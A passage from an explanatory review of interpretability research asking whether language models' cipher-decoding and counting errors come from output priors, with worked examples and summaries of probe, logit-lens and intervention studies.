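| Message | "Stay here!" | "Stay hero!" | Odds of "hero" against "here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fgnl urer!" | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| "Fgnl ureb!" | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The model answers "here" both times, but the last letter still raised the odds of "hero" by a factor of about 350. Under Bayes' rule, the odds are the prior odds multiplied by the evidence from the message. The prior odds are the same in both rows, so dividing one row's odds by the other's cancels the prior odds and leaves only the effect of the message.

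This comparison shows whether the model used the letter, but not whether it applied a rule or remembered a word. Nonsense words would help to tell these apart. If changing one letter of the message makes a model prefer "marwill" to "marwall", the model cannot be relying on whole words it has seen in rot-13.

Researchers could also ask the model directly which answer is correct, but a wrong reply would be hard to interpret. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested six models on English grammar by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and by asking the models about the sentences. Comparing probabilities usually gave better results. Models that did better than chance when asked were more accurate when the prompt included both sentences than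 when it included only one.

Hu and Levy conclude that a failure to answer such questions does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. They also discuss Roni Katzir's objection that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so any failure is a failure of competence. They reply that a model may contain the relevant information without being able to use it to answer a particular question.

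The distinction needs some adjustment for ciphers. Researchers use grammar tests to measure whether a model prefers the more natural sentence, but that preference interferes with a cipher test, where the relevant knowledge is how the probabilities change when the message changes.

This experiment requires the model's token probabilities, which can be hard to get. Hu and Levy left out GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide them for its chat models. An open model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which could decode some ciphers when it wrote out its steps, would be a better choice.

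### What behaviour supports in each task

| Task | Best-supported explanation of the errors | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sentence | An output prior acting on an unreliable method for reordering words | Why the method is unreliable |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | Mainly an output prior, since common words gave no clear advantage in the other direction | Whether the model also remembers some words |
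| Decode rot-13 directly | An output prior, probably with some memory for words or parts of words | Whether GPT-4 also has a rule for single letters |
| Decode a cipher with written steps | A noisy letter rule and an output prior, with extra help from memory in rot-13 | How the model combines them |
| Decode rare shifts directly | No general rule that GPT-4 could use reliably | Whether it has such a rule but fails to use it |
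| Recall birthdays | Missing or incomplete memories | How much the model remembers when its answer is wrong |

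## What do measurements inside models show?

When an open model decodes a message as "Stay here!" instead of "Stay hero!", researchers can look for signs of "hero" in the numbers it computes between reading the message and writing the answer. If a separate output prior caused the error, "hero" should be readable from those numbers, and a part of the model closer to the output should then make "here" more probable. Switching that part off should make the model answer "hero". If "hero" is never present in those numbers, the fault probably lies in how the model represents the cipher.

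A prior also corrects mistakes, so removing it should make the model worse at decoding common words. If accuracy rose on both common and rare words, the researchers would probably have removed some other fault.

OpenAI has not released GPT-4's parameters, so outside researchers cannot run this test on the model that produced most of the cipher results. They use open models instead, most of which are much smaller.

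### Probes, the logit lens and interventions

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds to these numbers. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's state separately. After the last layer, the prediction head turns the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

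A probe is a small classifier trained to read something from the hidden state, such as the number of r's in a word. If it works on words it was not trained on, the hidden state contains that information, but the model may not use it. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), a study of counting in models that take images and text, therefore treats its probe results as correlational until an experiment changes the model's activity.

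The logit lens applies the model's own prediction head, without extra training, to the hidden state of an earlier layer. This shows which token the model would choose if it stopped there. But the prediction head is fitted to the last layer, and Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Competition of Mechanisms* that the method can mislead, especially in early layers.

Interventions change the model's activity and measure what happens to the answer. Researchers can switch a part off (ablation), push the hidden state in a chosen direction (steering), or copy activity from one prompt into another (patching). Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used patching with pairs of questions such as how many a's there are in "apple" and in "ada". Suppose a model favours the answer "1" by 2 logits for "apple" and disfavours it by 1 logit for "ada". If copying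 one part's activity from the "apple" run into the "ada" run makes the model favour "1" by 0.5, the copy has restored half of the difference:

(0.5 − (−1)) / (2 − (−1)) = 0.5

Only interventions can show that a part of the model affects the answer. But switching off a part can also disrupt unrelated processing, so a changed answer is weak evidence of an override, though the evidence is much stronger if the new answer is correct.

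### Word frequency near the output

Some models have a built-in preference for common words at the very end of the network. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied a list of numbers called a bias, which GPT-2 adds to the hidden state just before it computes the logits. The logit of token i is

h · wᵢ + b · wᵢ

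where h is the hidden state before this addition, b is the bias, wᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the token, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The first term depends on the text. The second is a fixed bonus for each token, whatever the prompt. In GPT-2 small, its rank correlation with the token's frequency was 0.78.

This is close to Bayes' rule in logarithms, where an answer's score is its log likelihood plus its log prior. Suppose the text favours "owl" over "own" by 10 to 1, but the bonus for "own" is 3 logits higher (invented numbers). That multiplies the odds of "own" by e³, or about 20, so "own" ends up about twice as probable as "owl".

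Kobayashi and colleagues removed the bias and measured how far the models' average predictions were from the word frequencies in their training text. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

| Model | With the bias | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |
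| BERT base, a model that fills in blanks | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Removing the bias made common words less probable and rare words more probable, so the evidence is causal. But the effect almost disappeared in the larger GPT-2 models. A model that predicted every word of a text correctly would also match its word frequencies, so matching them is not a fault in itself. Kobayashi and colleagues measured predictions and generated text, not accuracy on tasks with one right answer.

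Newer models may handle frequency differently. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Llama models have no such bias at this point. The study itself examined single neurons in the last layer. In Pythia 410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, it found that the less certain the model was about the next token, the closer its predictions came to plain token frequencies, as expected under the Bayesian account.

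Stolfo and colleagues then held individual neurons at their average activity. Some of these neurons had a large effect on how close the predictions were to token frequencies, so this evidence is causal too. Unexpectedly, one of them moves the predictions towards token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones when it is more active. They infer that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, and that this neuron partly corrects the excess. Switching off every part of the model that responds to frequency might therefore strengthen its preference for common words.

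These components act on single tokens, but the probability of an output depends on the whole string. A fixed preference for common tokens gives a sentence the same total boost when its words are shuffled, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 did worse on shuffled sentences in reversal and Pig Latin. The preference for "own" over "owl" after "a bridge of their" depends on context, so other parts of the network must also contribute to it.

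### Remembered facts against the prompt

Ortu and colleagues studied a preference that does depend on context. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", in which the remembered answer, "Apple", conflicted with the prompt's answer, "Google". Their 10,000 prompts used facts the models could complete correctly.

GPT-2 small gave the prompt's answer 96% of the time. Using the logit lens, Ortu and colleagues found that both answers gained strength through the network and competed mainly in the later layers. Two attention heads, which are units within attention blocks, accounted for most of the effect favouring the remembered fact. They lowered the score of the prompt's answer (such as "Google") rather than raising the score of the remembered one (such as "Apple").

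When the researchers multiplied the attention that these two heads paid to "Google" by five, GPT-2 predicted the remembered fact 50% of the time instead of 4%. A similar change to three attention values in Pythia 6.9B raised the rate from 30% to 50%. Switching off the two heads in GPT-2 reduced the rate from 4.13% to 0.65%.

This is causal evidence that a few parts of a network can suppress an answer the model would otherwise give. Pythia 6.9B also chose the remembered fact more often when the two answers were similar in meaning, almost 45% of the time for very similar pairs. Models may be less likely to give an unusual answer when a similar, more familiar one is available, as the cipher errors also suggest. But here the model only had to copy the unusual answer from the prompt, whereas in a cipher it would have to work the answer out.

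Newer models may be harder to control in this way. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found that the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised.

### Answers that a model recognises but does not write

A model can fail to write an answer even when its hidden states distinguish that answer from wrong ones. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 factual questions. They drew 1,000 answers from each model for every question and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then used a probe to estimate whether each candidate answer was correct from the model's hidden state for that question and answer.

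One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores for six candidates were:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
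| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Gekhman and colleagues pair each correct answer with each wrong one and define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Gemma's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight.

The probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score from the models' output probabilities across the three models. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

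This evidence comes from probes, not interventions, and it does not show that the model had reached the answer internally and then failed to output it. The researchers gave the model each candidate, and recognising "Volvo Buses" is easier than generating it. The probe also had the advantage of training on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same kinds. Using it to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

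A similar result for ciphers would show that a model's hidden state distinguishes "Stay hero!" from "Stay here!" when the model is given both. It would not show whether the model ever decoded "hero" itself.

### Frequency also affects representations

Common facts seem to have a simpler internal form than rare ones. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from its hidden state for "Miles Davis" to one that produces "trumpet". In some relations, a single formula approximates this step for nearly every pair:

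o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the hidden state for the subject, o is the final state that produces the answer, and W and b are numbers that the researchers estimated from eight examples. To test a formula, they used it to edit the hidden state for one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Their quality score is the share of edits that produced the intended answer.

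In the OLMo models, whose training text is public, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer appeared together, and 0.59 with the frequency of the answer alone. The scores were nearly perfect once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B.

The edits test the formula causally, but the link with frequency is a correlation, because nobody changed the training text to see whether the representations changed. A model can also answer correctly without the simple form. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although edits worked for only 44% of the stars and each star appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average.

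The result still makes it harder to assume that a model's internal representation is sound and only its output is biased. If a model stores rot-13 partly as pairs such as "urer" and "here", it may represent common pairs better than rare ones, and accuracy could depend on frequency even without an output prior. However, the study is more like the birthday test than a cipher task, because no rule lets a model work out that Miles Davis played the trumpet.

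### Inside models that miscount

Researchers have tested this more directly with counting, by looking for the correct total inside models that give the wrong one. Datta and colleagues asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter appears in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models did little better than guessing. Gemma and Qwen nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

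At the last token of the word, probes predicted the correct count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words that were not in the probes' training data. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, probe accuracy in Qwen 2.5 3B was always below 80%. Some of the information about the count therefore did not reach that position.

Using the logit lens, Datta and colleagues found that the last layer raised the probability of Qwen's usual answer by about 30 percentage points. They conclude that late layers suppress the correct count. This looks like an output prior for "1", though their method partly guarantees the result. They tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one, using only questions the model got wrong, so the difference had to be positive at the end. It is close to zero in early layers, where neither number has much probability,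 so it had to grow somewhere. Patching gave their conclusion some causal support, since one attention head in Qwen's last layer consistently worked against the correct answer. They did not test whether removing the late components would correct the answers.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, went further with a simpler task. The prompt repeated the word "apple" ten times and asked how many times it appeared:

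| Model | Answer with spaces between words | Answer with commas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 10 |

Probes predicted the number of words almost perfectly from the first layer on in Llama 3.2 1B. Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to single MLP blocks 85% to 93% of the way through the network. The clearest case is Llama 3.2 3B. The logit lens gave the correct answer, 10, in layers 24 and 25, and an MLP block in layer 26 then changed it to 14.

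The results for Llama 3.2 1B are less clear. An MLP block changed the logit lens reading from 12 to 8, both wrong, although the correct answer, 10, was among the top five candidates afterwards. The probe could also have predicted the count from the length of the prompt, since each extra "apple" adds one token. Qwen 2.5 3B may have used length too, since its answer was still ten apples when one of the ten words was "banana".

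Venkatesh reports that switching off the responsible block changed the wrong answer. This is causal evidence, but it doesn't show that the right answer was restored. Even a complete repair would not show a preference for common numbers, since 14 is surely rarer in text than 10. The block also had its effect only with some inputs. It responded differently to repeated digits, and in two of the three failing models commas were enough to correct the answer. A late override can therefore be a learned reaction to a particular kind of prompt, unrelated to output probability.

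Late layers also produce correct answers. When the list had ten different words, an MLP block in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B wrote the correct answer, 10. Venkatesh also cites earlier intervention experiments on arithmetic, which showed that late MLP blocks add information about the result.

For longer lists, a model may have no exact total to override. Dai and Fan probed six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and could read the count at every depth they tested, but they found no place where the exact count was readable once a list exceeded the model's counting limit. The round numbers that models give for very long lists therefore look more like guesses than corruptions of a correct total.

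Dai and Fan also shifted the internal count at every item of the list, from the middle layers onward. In three of the six models, a shift of one item moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5, while random shifts of the same size had little effect. These three models evidently used this count. The shifts had no effect in the other three models, although a probe could read their counts equally well, so reading a count with a probe does not show that the model uses it.

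Steering can also improve an answer. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, researchers pushed the hidden state of InternVL2-1B, a small model for images and text, in the direction that their probe associated with the count. This raised accuracy on simple test images, and pushing in random directions did not have the same effect. Pushing too hard undid the benefit, and the results varied with the type of image. This is causal evidence that a model can represent a count better than it reports it, although the researchers added a signal rather than removing a prior.

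*RepProbe* (2026) describes a comparable gap in a model that counts repeated actions in videos. The model's answers clustered on a few numbers whatever the true count. A probe trained on 1,000 labelled clips read the count much more accurately from the final hidden state, which the prediction head also uses. The probe was no more complex than the prediction head, so the information was in a usable form. But the probe had to learn only one task. Without an intervention, it is also unclear whether the clustering came from a preference for those numbers or from a prediction head that had never learned to read this kind of count.

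### The missing experiment on ciphers

No study seems to have traced the steps from input to answer that produce the probability gap in ciphers, or that make GPT-4 count more accurately when the total is a familiar number. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) used the logit lens to find English words inside a 70-billion-parameter model trained to write its reasoning in rot-13, but it did not compare probable words with improbable ones. *ALICE* (2025) used probes to follow a network layer by layer as it solved substitution ciphers, in which any letter can stand for any other. That network was built to solve these ciphers, so the results are weak evidence about general language models.

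A direct test would need an open model that decodes some messages correctly and fails on others. Researchers could train probes to read each decoded letter from the model's activations, then check whether the probes detect the o of "hero" when the model writes "here". They would have to train the probes on random strings, because a probe trained on ordinary words could itself learn that "her" usually continues with an e, and would then make the same mistake as the model.

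Researchers could then look for the layer at which "here" becomes more probable than "hero", switch off the parts responsible, and test the model again on both rare and common words.
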